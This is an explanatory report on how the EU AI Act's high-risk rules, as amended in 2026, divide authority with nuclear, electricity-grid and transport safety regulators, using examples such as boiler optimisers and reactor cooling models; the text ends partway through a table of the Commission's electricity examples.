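# General AI law and sector safety regulators in nuclear power, electricity grids and transport

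## How general AI laws and sector safety regulators work

A general AI law applies to artificial intelligence across the whole economy, from hiring software to hospital scanners. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which EU legislators passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Nuclear plants, electricity grids, aircraft, railways and road vehicles had their own safety regulators long before the Act. Each of these sector regulators has legal powers over safety in one industry. An AI system inside a power plant or a train can therefore fall under two authorities, or under none if each set of rules leaves it to the other.

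A gas-fired power plant might use software to adjust its equipment. Every few seconds, the software reads temperatures, pressures and exhaust gases, predicts how the boiler will respond, and moves fuel valves and air dampers so that the plant burns less gas for the same output. The vendor sells it as a way to save fuel. A bad adjustment would usually waste some gas, but it could also trip the unit off the grid or, unless a separate protection system prevented it, push the boiler towards a pressure or fuel-air mixture that could kill someone in the building.

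In the EU, a plant may be able to start using AI software without approval from anyone outside the plant and the vendor. This depends on what the sector regulator examines, what the AI Act requires, and whether the software counts as a "safety component", which determines the outcome of most infrastructure cases under the Act.

### What sector regulators control

A nuclear regulator licenses a facility. The operator submits a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The regulator's engineers examine it before the reactor may run. The licence ties the operator to a design and a set of operating limits, so a later change to safety equipment, including software, generally needs new analysis and sometimes the regulator's consent.

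Aviation and road vehicle authorities approve each type of aircraft or vehicle. Once the manufacturer shows that the design meets the technical rules, aircraft or cars built to that design can enter service without a full examination of each one.

Grid regulators mostly enforce reliability standards on the companies that run power plants and transmission lines, auditing them and penalising breaches. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards, and the US federal energy regulator approves them for the United States. These standards concern how a plant behaves towards the grid, and an auditor may never examine the software that produces that behaviour.

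A gas plant falls mostly in this last category, though it also needs boiler inspections and environmental permits. So the strength of sector oversight varies widely. A nuclear regulator could refuse to let a reactor run with the fuel-saving software until its engineers had studied it, while the gas plant's regulators might first hear of the software after a fault.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

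The AI Act regulates the software rather than the plant, and its duties fall on two main parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the plant's operating company is the deployer. A company that builds the software for its own use is both.

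Heavy duties arise only for a high-risk AI system, the most closely regulated category that the Act still permits. The whole amended statute appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version. Under it the provider of a high-risk system must:

- run a risk management process for the system's whole life, test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level;
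- use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, with attention to the setting where the system will work;
- write technical documentation before sale, and build the system so that it logs events automatically;
- design it so that people can oversee it, override its output, and stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state;
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against tampering with the training data.

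Under the data rule, records from a plant burning one grade of gas might not be enough for the boiler software at a plant burning another. The oversight rule would require that control-room staff have a working way to take back control of the valves.

The deployer has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the national authority and either the provider or the distributor. It must also report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

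A utility that puts a general-purpose AI system, one able to do many kinds of task, to a high-risk use becomes the system's provider and takes on all the provider's duties listed above. The original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. If it had, the utility must meet those duties for a model that it did not build and may have little ability to inspect.

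Before an AI system for infrastructure is sold, it must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements. Unlike with aircraft, no outside examiner is involved. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, providers of these systems follow "internal control": they check their own quality management and documentation, declare conformity, and affix the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. National market surveillance authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for some systems built on general-purpose models, can demand the file afterwards and act on what they find. So even where the AI Act applies in full to the plant software, no public authority approves it in advance.

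### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways in which an AI system becomes high-risk. One applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It has two conditions, and the Commission's reading is that both must be met. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment.

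The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. For products covered by Section B, which include aircraft, trains and road vehicles, the requirements apply only through changes to the sector's own law. Large boilers generally come under the pressure equipment rules, so software that served as a boiler's over-pressure protection could fall under Section A.

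The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 2 covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, even if no product law applies. A provider can avoid the classification if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment that a person will make. Software that moves valves by itself would be hard to fit within those exceptions, but a tool that drafts a maintenance summary for an engineer would fit more easily. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasoning and register the system.

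Some systems qualify by both routes. The provider then follows the conformity procedure in the Section A product law, which, unlike the infrastructure route, may require an outside examiner.

### What counts as a safety component

Both routes use the same term for infrastructure, which legislators changed in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows the original wording next to the new. A component qualifies if it passes either of two tests.

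| Test | Original wording, 2024 | Wording since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The component "fulfils a safety function" for the product or AI system. The definition does not explain the phrase. | Same test, with an explanation: a component does this "where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. |
| Failure | Its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". | Unchanged. |

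The new explanation ties the function test to what the provider intends. Legislators also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which affect what counts as a safety component. Paragraph 1a excludes systems that serve only to help users, improve performance or efficiency, automate tasks, add convenience or check quality, provided the use is unrelated to safety. Paragraph 1b includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), its summary of the vote, states that products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face high-risk duties, provided that a failure poses no health or safety risk.

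The boiler vendor's stated purpose is to save fuel, so the software fails the function test, and paragraph 1a seems to release it. Its classification then depends on whether a malfunction could hurt someone. The vendor may argue that it could not, because relief valves and an independent burner trip would catch any dangerous setting. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the plant rather than the AI, and the vendor may know the plant poorly. Nobody has to check the claim in advance. The duty to document and register applies to providers who claim an exception for a system that falls within Annex III. On the plain wording, a provider who decides that its software is not a safety component has nothing to file.

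The boundary is harder to find because the failure test in the definition mentions property, while paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. Suppose a fault in the optimiser could wreck a turbine costing many millions but could not injure anyone. The optimiser would meet the definition, but it would arguably fall outside paragraphs 1a and 1b, read together.

The second concerns critical infrastructure. Recital 55 of the 2024 Act, which DATUREX reproduces, describes safety components there as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself but "which are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in data centres. On this description, a fire alarm is a safety component, but a controller that the plant cannot run without may not be, even though its failure could do more harm. Recitals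 explain a law but do not bind by themselves, and the failure test in the binding text does not exclude systems that the infrastructure needs in order to function.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the amending law, attributes the postponement from 2 August 2026 to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own finding that standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates.

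A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can also keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties, until it significantly changes the design. Power plants run for decades, so control software installed in November 2027 and left largely unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules for much of that time.

### Gap, duplication and conflict

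Three things can go wrong when a general law meets a sector regulator.

A gap is a hazard that no regulator with legal authority examines. For example, there is a gap when the grid regulator audits a plant's output, the AI authority accepts that the plant's software is only an optimiser, and nobody studies what the software does when a sensor drifts.

Duplication means that two authorities require substantially the same work for the same hazard, as when the vendor has to write up one valve failure in a different format for each.

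In a conflict, an operator cannot satisfy both authorities. For example, the AI rules might require that staff can switch the software off at any moment, while the plant's operating permit forbids running the boiler without it.

Gaps are the hardest problem to notice because companies complain about duplication and conflict, but a gap draws no complaints until there is an accident. These problems can also occur together. For example, two authorities can demand the same risk file from a vendor while neither examines the sensor. Lawmakers can find duplication by counting the paperwork, but to find gaps they have to check who examined each hazard.

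EU legislators seem to have been undecided about how much the AI Act duplicates existing product laws. In one recital of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the Act complements the Annex I product laws "without duplicating them" because it deals with risks particular to AI. Elsewhere in the same law, they acknowledged possible overlaps with the machinery rules and created a mechanism to reduce duplication. Both statements can be true of different requirements. A rule on poisoned training data has no counterpart in an older boiler code, but a general duty to identify and reduce hazards almost certainly does.

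### Four ways to divide authority

The clearest way to divide responsibility is to exclude a sector from the general law, as the AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Exclusion ends duplication, but it leaves a gap wherever the remaining regulator has no staff or legal basis for examining AI, because problems missed there can't be caught under the general law.

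Lawmakers can instead write the general requirements into sector law, as Section B does. An aviation or rail authority keeps its procedures, and the people who write its detailed rules must take the AI requirements into account. Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly. In July 2026 legislators moved machinery into Section B; Parliament had proposed moving every Section A law there, according to Cuatrecasas. The drawback is that the requirements have no force in a sector until its laws absorb them, which the European Parliament and Council expect to happen "in due course".

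A third method, the equivalence clause, sets aside part of one law where the other gives comparable protection. Article 2(13) of the amended AI Act lets the Commission limit particular requirements for Annex I systems where a Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, so long as overall protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers the Act gives it) that name the systems and requirements concerned. A narrower clause already covers cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Equivalence clauses keep both laws in force and reduce duplicate work, but judging whether two differently worded rules protect equally well takes knowledge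 of both fields. If the judgment is too generous, it leaves a gap in protection even though the rules appear to provide full coverage.

The last option is to apply both laws in full and simplify the paperwork. This is the normal arrangement under Section A, where a manufacturer can add the AI material to its existing product file and have it assessed in the same procedure. Infrastructure systems under Annex III are also subject to both, since the AI Act displaces neither the grid's reliability rules nor the plant's permits, but their providers get less help combining the requirements. They may combine risk and quality management with similar processes under other EU law, but the Act has no such provision for procedures that exist only in a national operating permit. Applying both laws makes it most likely that someone examines each hazard, but it costs the most and is the only one of the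 four arrangements that leaves the operator to resolve conflicts between the laws.

### The basic case for each side

Supporters of a general AI law argue that the duty to test for a given fault should not depend on the customer, since a power plant, a hospital and a railway may all buy systems built on the same underlying model, with the same weaknesses. A single law would apply the same duty to each. They also argue that it lets a country gather scarce AI expertise in one place. The risks that the European Parliament and Council list as inherent to AI, among them unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and openness to attack, are similar across industries, so an authority that sees hundreds of systems will recognise failures that a sector inspector rarely encounters. So far, though, the EU has centralised rules more than expertise. Infrastructure providers assess themselves, and the national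 authorities meant to hold the expertise were set up late, which contributed to the law's delay.

The case for sector regulation is that judging an AI system's risks requires knowledge of the equipment it controls. A wrong valve setting on a boiler may cause a nuisance or an explosion, depending on the relief valves, burner controls, maintenance and the habits of the night shift. A regulator needs to know these details to apply the AI Act's threshold test, which is whether a failure would endanger anyone. It also needs them to apply the Act's requirement that people can stop a system in a safe state, because freezing the valves in place may be safe at steady load but dangerous halfway through start-up. Sector regulators have this knowledge, and some can also stop the equipment itself. A nuclear regulator can shut a reactor and an aviation authority can ground a fleet. AI authorities lack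 this power, though they can order a vendor to withdraw its software. But the power to stop a plant prevents accidents only if the regulator finds the fault in time, and long experience with boilers is little help in working out why a model that passed every test fails on readings unlike any in its training data.

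## AI in nuclear plants, which the EU leaves to nuclear regulators

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place AI safety components in nuclear energy production outside the AI Act's high-risk infrastructure category, even though Annex III of the Act lists electricity supply. AI safety components in a nuclear plant's "electricity components" could still fall inside the category.

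### Where the exclusion comes from

No clause in the AI Act exempts nuclear plants, but the Commission infers an exclusion from the Act's definition of "critical infrastructure". The Act takes that definition from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law under which member states identify the operators that society most depends on and make them prepare for floods, sabotage and similar threats. Under Recital 5 of the directive, electricity generation can include the transmission parts of nuclear power plants, "where deemed appropriate", but excludes the specifically nuclear elements that treaties and other EU law already cover. The Commission reasons that if the reactor is not part of electricity generation under the directive, it is not part of the AI Act's infrastructure category either.

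The most important of those treaties is the Euratom Treaty, which has governed civil nuclear energy since the 1950s and is separate from the treaties behind most EU law. The EU adopted a nuclear safety directive under Euratom in 2009 and strengthened it in 2014. The directive requires each member state to have an independent nuclear regulator and gives the licence holder the main responsibility for safety. It contains no rules specific to AI.

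The legal argument is open to challenge. A recital is not binding even within its own directive, and the Commission is applying this one to a law with a different purpose. The resilience directive is about keeping services running through a disaster, whereas the AI Act is about faulty software. Legislators could have had good reasons to exclude reactors from the directive but not from the AI Act. The existence of a separate treaty does not settle the question either. In *Austria v Commission* (2020), a case about British state aid for the Hinkley Point C plant, the EU's Court of Justice held that ordinary EU law applies to nuclear energy where the Euratom treaty has no specific rules. A court might still side with the Commission, since legislators chose to borrow the directive's definition and nuclear safety has its own body of law.

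For now, the exclusion that vendors would rely on is in draft guidelines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission must publish final guidelines by 1 August 2027. The Commission has to revise the draft in any case, because it quotes the definition of "safety component" that legislators replaced in July. The nuclear paragraphs do not depend on the old definition, so they could stay the same. South Korea's general AI law, by contrast, names nuclear facilities.

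The exclusion is also narrower than the one for military systems. An AI system that a nuclear operator uses to select job applicants is still high-risk under the employment category, and a company that supplies a general-purpose model must still meet the obligations for such models. But none of these obligations requires anyone to examine how an AI system could affect a reactor.

### Whether product law reaches the plant

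The European Commission notes that AI systems outside the infrastructure category can still be classed as high-risk through Annex I, which covers products. A nuclear plant contains several of these products, including pressure equipment, lifts, machinery and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

The Pressure Equipment Directive excludes items designed specifically for nuclear use whose failure could release radioactivity. It therefore does not cover the reactor vessel or the main cooling circuit, although the vessel is pressure equipment in the everyday sense. The AI Act cannot bring them back under the directive because, as the European Commission explains in its chapter on Annex I, the Act does not extend a product law to products that the law does not already cover. Machinery law also excludes machines whose compliance with it might undermine a plant's nuclear safety. Because legislators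 moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's requirements apply to an ordinary crane at the plant only through machinery law.

Annex I can still cover conventional equipment, such as an auxiliary boiler or an office lift, but only if the AI system meets both of the Annex I conditions. Annex I therefore stops roughly where radioactivity begins, and that point differs between reactor designs. In a pressurised water reactor, the steam that drives the turbine comes from a separate water circuit. In a boiling water reactor, it comes directly from the core and carries some radioactivity, so the exclusion could reach further into the turbine hall.

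### One plant, two cooling systems

Suppose a vendor sells a model, trained on data, that controls cooling equipment. It reads temperatures, flows and vibration, predicts when something will overheat, and adjusts pumps and valves in advance. If that fails, it shuts the equipment down. A nuclear plant buys two copies, one to help cool the reactor and the other to cool a large transformer in the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. Both copies handle a slowly drifting sensor badly, because the training data contained few examples of one.

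The vendor has none of the AI Act's high-risk duties for the copy of its system that controls reactor cooling, including the duty to use representative training data. But control of reactor cooling belongs in the plant's safety case, so the nuclear regulator can refuse to let the plant use that copy.

The transformer copy prevents a fire, so it probably counts as a safety component. Under the draft guidelines, it is high-risk if a member state has formally identified the plant's operator as a critical entity. The vendor may not know whether this has happened, because the Commission does not expect operators to disclose it. If the system is high-risk, the vendor must meet the full list of AI duties and check its own compliance. The nuclear regulator may also take an interest, because a reactor needs cooling for a long time after shutdown and the power for its pumps normally arrives through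 the switchyard. If that supply fails, the plant depends on its emergency generators.

The same model is therefore subject to AI-specific duties in its less dangerous use, while its more dangerous use in a nuclear plant requires outside examination first. This is reasonable if the nuclear examination covers what the AI duties would have covered, including the drifting sensor.

The turbine hall is harder to classify. The turbine and generator are not part of the reactor, but they produce electricity rather than transmit it, and the resilience directive mentions only transmission parts. The Commission's phrase "electricity components" could include the generator, although the same paragraph of the draft excludes AI systems deployed within nuclear power plants from the category. US regulators similarly had to decide where reactor equipment ends and grid equipment begins when they divided responsibility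 for cybersecurity.

The Commission's draft is also unclear about software that works across the whole site. An agent that balanced reactor cooling against the load on the transformer might be high-risk because of what it did in the switchyard. The nuclear paragraphs suggest that the AI Act's duties would not apply to what it did in the reactor building. Elsewhere, however, the draft treats linked AI systems as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it mentions agents that coordinate their actions. That passage suggests that the duties would apply in the reactor building too.

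### How nuclear regulators decide what proof to demand

Nuclear regulators were dealing with software in reactors long before anyone proposed a general AI law. They start with the function a system must perform, then consider the technology. In Britain, engineers put each safety function in one of three categories. Category A functions play a principal role in keeping the plant safe, category B functions make a significant contribution, and category C covers the rest. Emergency reactor shutdown is a category A function, so the equipment that performs it must meet the strictest standards for design, testing and independence, whatever technology it uses.

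The other main idea is defence in depth, in which designers provide several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. If a control system lets the temperature rise, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down, and if fuel is damaged anyway, a containment building holds in the radioactive material. Regulators care a great deal about whether the layers are truly independent, because two layers that share a sensor, a power supply or software can fail together.

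A learned model fits badly into this scheme. With conventional software, an engineer can start from a written requirement, find the code that implements it and work out what happens when an input is wrong. A trained neural network has no line of code for "close the valve above this temperature", because its behaviour depends on a large number of numerical values set during training. Engineers can still test it, but proving high reliability by testing alone is slow.

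Testing an AI function for reliability is slow. If a safety case requires the function to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. This is because a function that failed exactly once in 10,000 demands on average would have a (1 − 0.0001)^*n* chance of passing *n* tests in a row, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tests. The tests must also resemble the emergencies that the plant could face, and serious reactor emergencies are so rare that most test cases have to come from simulation. Conventional software has the same statistical problem, but its engineers can add evidence from analysing the code. Retraining an AI model also changes what is being tested, so earlier results may no longer count.

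Relying less on the model avoids much of this. If a simple, independent device limits what the AI can do, the safety case can rest mainly on that device. The reactor cooling model might adjust pumps within a narrow range, while a conventional circuit trips the reactor whenever the temperature gets too high. The regulator would then need strong proof about the circuit but weaker proof about the model.

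### The three-country principles of 2024

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applied this thinking to AI in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They sorted AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without people.

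| Region | If the AI fails | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Little or no effect on safety or security | People, with the AI's help | The operator may have more freedom in how it uses the system. |
| Two | Little or no effect on safety or security | The AI, under supervision or alone | The operator must maintain the model and control changes to it, and staff may have less time to step in. |
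| Three | Possibly a significant effect | People, with the AI's help | Staff can check the output before acting, and the checking has to be robust because a hidden error could affect safety. |
| Four | Possibly a significant effect | The AI, under supervision or alone | Staff may not be able to check in time, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier systems must limit the harm. |

The regulators give AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems as their example for region three. Their example for region four is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, which would include the reactor cooling model. They distinguish this kind of autonomy from ordinary automation. An existing reactor protection system also acts by itself, but it follows fixed rules, such as tripping the reactor when a measurement passes a limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody anticipated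 or programmed it to handle.

The AI Act treats autonomy differently. The European Commission explains that, in the infrastructure category, a human in the loop has no effect on whether a system's intended purpose makes it high-risk. Human involvement matters only for some of the exceptions, and a vendor cannot escape the category just by adding a requirement for human approval. The nuclear scheme, unlike the Commission's, shows an inspector how long the staff would have to catch a mistake.

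The regulators write that existing nuclear standards "were not written with AI technologies in mind". They suggest that an operator find the closest standards, list where these don't fit, and address those gaps with either AI-specific techniques or conventional equipment that the standards fully cover. For an AI system that gives advice in a control room, the operator would start with the standards for control rooms, software and safety classification. The regulators also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, which will often rule out AI. They write that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so high that AI would be very hard to justify.

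The regulators are more welcoming where AI takes people out of danger. A robot could replace a worker who handles radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The risk that the robot damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the worker avoids. A rule based only on what happens when the AI fails would not count this benefit, because the current work harms people even when nothing goes wrong.

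The three agencies state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that approval by one of them does not commit the others. They also give no method for calculating the risk in each region of the table. An operator has to judge how much a failure would matter before it can place a system in the table, and that may be the hardest thing to know about a new kind of AI.

### The UK's AI sandboxes

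ONR has gone beyond principles and run two regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a possible use of AI before anyone seeks approval for it. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, by ONR and the Environment Agency, is the final report on the pilot. Participants stated the problem or opportunity, drew up a mock safety, security and environment case, and then examined it in short "sprint" workshops and longer "deep dives". One application they studied was AI for structural integrity, which concerns whether components are still sound enough to do their job.

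The pilot exposed a shortage of benchmarks for regulating AI. The two regulators wrote that there was "limited established relevant good practice" to draw on, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. British nuclear inspectors depend on such benchmarks because the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors usually judge this by comparing a proposal with what good operators already do.

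The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 on a government grant of £261,028, according to ONR (2025). It dealt with computer vision, in which a model learns from labelled images to identify, classify or flag what a camera records. ONR (2026) reports that more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four industry examples covering two applications. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the defence nuclear regulator took part, as did companies including Sellafield, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builder of Hinkley Point C. Including several regulators in one exercise is an inexpensive way to find duplication early, since a company can hear conflicting demands together and ask the regulators to resolve them.

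Regulators are limited in what they can learn about control from the exercise, because neither application had the AI operating plant equipment. An image classifier can miss a crack, which may matter a great deal, but somebody normally has time to look at the image again. A mock safety case also cannot show how a model behaves after two years of ageing sensors and software updates.

International work has a similar emphasis. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise on AI for monitoring nuclear plants in real time, run by the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Participants again built a use case and a mock safety case, this time including safeguards, the measures that guard against diverting nuclear material to weapons. Real-time monitoring is closer to control than image inspection, because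 operators may act on a reading within minutes, but they still take the final action themselves.

Some of ONR's expertise comes from outside. It commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to write *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which outlines a programme of work for regulating and assessing AI. ONR's *Characterisation of AI*, a technical study for the regulator, covers topics including testing and how to control updates. Its overview of international standards lists three, none specific to nuclear plants: one on AI and functional safety, one on managing AI within an organisation, and one on AI in road vehicles. Hiring consultants is a sensible way for a regulator to learn a new field, but ONR will need enough specialists of its own to challenge both a company's safety case and its own consultants.

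This gives some support to a general AI law, since ONR is already drawing on knowledge from other sectors. But the AI Act could not yet have supplied the missing benchmark. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard concerns quality management, so an inspector could not have used it to determine how much testing a cooling model needs.

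### US guidance and the operator at the controls

In 2024, the US NRC had the Southwest Research Institute, a research contractor, look for places where AI would not fit the agency's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its rules. Some guides assume that a person will carry out an action. Others describe test programmes that make no provision for AI, or training that assumes human operators. These gaps differ from gaps in authority between two regulators, because the NRC has the power to examine the AI system. However, an inspector who follows the guide may not ask the right question about it.

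The assumption that a person is in charge also appears in binding rules. The NRC's licence conditions for conventional power reactors allow only licensed operators to use the controls and require one to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. They also set minimum crew sizes. An AI system can advise such a crew without much legal difficulty, but it could not take over the crew's job without a rule change or an exemption, however well it performed.

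Developers of very small reactors want more freedom, because a full crew could make a small plant uneconomic. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, under which a developer could justify its own staffing plan. For reactors that do not need human action to stay safe in an accident, it also proposed simpler operator licensing. The argument depends on the reactor's physics, since a bad decision by a remote operator or an AI does less harm if the core cools itself with nobody acting. In the terms of the three-country paper, the developer is trying to move the control system from region four to region two by lowering the consequences of failure, which may be easier than proving that the AI will not fail.

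That reasoning applies better to accidents than to deliberate interference. A remote control link gives an attacker a route into the plant, and a reactor that tolerates any single operator error might not tolerate a long series of harmful commands chosen by someone who understands the design. A regulator would have to examine the link and the reactor together.

### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

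The exclusion is easiest to defend for AI that directly controls reactor cooling. The nuclear regulator examines the system before use, and the AI Act would have added only the vendor's assessment of its own work. If the regulator is competent, omitting this self-assessment reduces safety only slightly.

Systems that an operator ranks as unimportant are more troubling. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that studies the turbine's maintenance records to identify tasks the plant could drop. Less maintenance could cause more false alarms that stop the turbine, and the reactor may then have to shut down too. Every such shutdown calls on the reactor's safety systems. If these fail once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to three triples the chance of a failure in any given year, even though the AI does not act on the reactor directly. The nuclear regulator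 might not hear of the software unless the operator's own review recognised the link to reactor safety.

The exclusion may not be causing the gap in this case. The European Commission does not class a comparable maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk, because the tool does not directly control safety functions and separate safety systems keep working. By the same reasoning, the turbine tool would probably not be high-risk either, even if the Commission deleted its nuclear paragraphs. It would be better for nuclear regulators to require operators to report any AI that could increase the number of reactor trips, however modest its official purpose.

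The exclusion removes some leverage over suppliers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A nuclear regulator's powers apply mainly to the plant operator. The regulator can refuse to approve a model whose maker will not explain how it was tested, and that threat is probably enough to make a specialist vendor cooperate. A large AI company with few nuclear customers might still decline. The plant would then do without the model, which is safe but may mean losing a tool that would have reduced risk.

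Users in other sectors could also miss lessons from failures in nuclear plants. If the transformer model misreads a drifting sensor and causes a serious incident, the vendor may have to report it to an AI authority, which can warn other users. If the copy in the reactor makes the same mistake, the report goes through nuclear channels, and a hospital or gas plant with related software may never hear of it. The AI authority and the nuclear regulator could fix this by agreeing to share incident reports, without giving the AI authority any power over reactors.

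The case for exclusion depends mainly on how capable the nuclear regulators are, and the three agencies behind the 2024 principles are all outside the EU. The Commission's draft does not require a national regulator to have AI specialists or a method for judging learned models before the exclusion applies. A small EU regulator that has never assessed a neural network would be solely responsible for the reactor cooling model, just as a large one with a dedicated team would be.

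## AI in electricity control rooms under the EU AI Act

Outside nuclear plants, the AI Act's infrastructure category covers electricity supply from the power station to the customer, but it may exclude most of the AI that a grid control room would use. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies two electricity examples as high-risk and seven as not high-risk, including software that predicts outages.

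A control room's main jobs are to keep generation equal to consumption from second to second, which in Europe holds the frequency near 50 hertz, and to keep every line and transformer within the load it can carry. Operators do this by telling power plants to produce more or less and by opening and closing switches, often hundreds of kilometres away. AI can forecast demand, pick out unusual readings or suggest which switch to open. It could also operate the switches itself, but none of the Commission's electricity examples does that.

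### The Commission's tests

The European Commission begins with what a system protects. To be a safety component in infrastructure, an AI system must perform one of six functions:

- detect situations that could directly cause physical harm;
- detect that equipment needs maintenance or inspection, where neglecting it could directly lead to harm;
- prevent harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal;
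- control or limit harm, for example by adjusting how the infrastructure behaves;
- reduce the consequences of a dangerous condition, for example with a safe stop;
- control or supervise another system that performs a safety function.

The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that only informs, supports, organises or optimises does not qualify, nor does a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties. The second exclusion is hard to reconcile with one of the Commission's own high-risk examples, the cameras, radar and drone controls that guard an electricity site against intruders, who are third parties.

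Relying on Recital 55 of the Act, the Commission also excludes systems that serve only cybersecurity. Its example is a tool that monitors the grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. The Commission reads this exclusion as limited to infrastructure, so a cybersecurity tool in a product covered by Annex I can still be a safety component if its failure could hurt someone. The exclusion is odd for electricity, where cyberattacks have had physical effects. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Other EU laws do cover attacks on the grid. The exclusion is harder to apply to a security tool that acts by itself. A tool that disconnects a substation's controller when it detects a possible intruder serves only cybersecurity, but a false alarm could leave operators unable to open a breaker.

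Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The European Commission does not explain how reliable the backup must be or whether it may share sensors with the AI. Backups are also harder to assess on grids, because some protect equipment by cutting people off. If the frequency in continental Europe falls to 49 hertz, relays start to disconnect customers automatically to save the rest of the system. A hospital may then have to run on its diesel generator even though the backup worked as intended.

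### The critical-entity condition

The Commission interprets the Act to mean that the system is high-risk only if the company using it is a designated critical entity. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these companies under the resilience directive, considering how many people rely on the service and how large an area an interruption would affect. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for companies, gives the same examples but omits this condition, which is in the guidelines, so a vendor who read only the page could miss it.

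The AI Act does not mention designation here, and the definition it borrows from the directive covers equipment and networks necessary for an essential service, whoever runs them. A list of designated companies gives a clear boundary and keeps AI duties away from a village utility whose worst failure would affect a few streets, but the boundary depends on the company rather than on what its software can do. An aggregator, for example, is a business that controls many small devices together and sells their combined flexibility. If it controls 200,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, it can move 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large reactor. The European Commission counts aggregation as part of electricity supply, but the aggregator's software would be high-risk only if a member state had designated the aggregator.

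The Commission also shifts between two versions of the condition, that a critical entity uses the system and that the vendor intends it for one. The difference matters because operators need not disclose that they are critical entities. The Commission responds that a critical entity can demand a compliant system in its purchasing contract without explaining why. In practice, the buyer's procurement staff may decide whether the vendor does the work needed to comply with the AI Act.

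### Similar tools on opposite sides of the line

The table sets out the Commission's main electricity examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure. |
| Detection of unusual data patterns in grid operation, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | The tool supports critical functions. |
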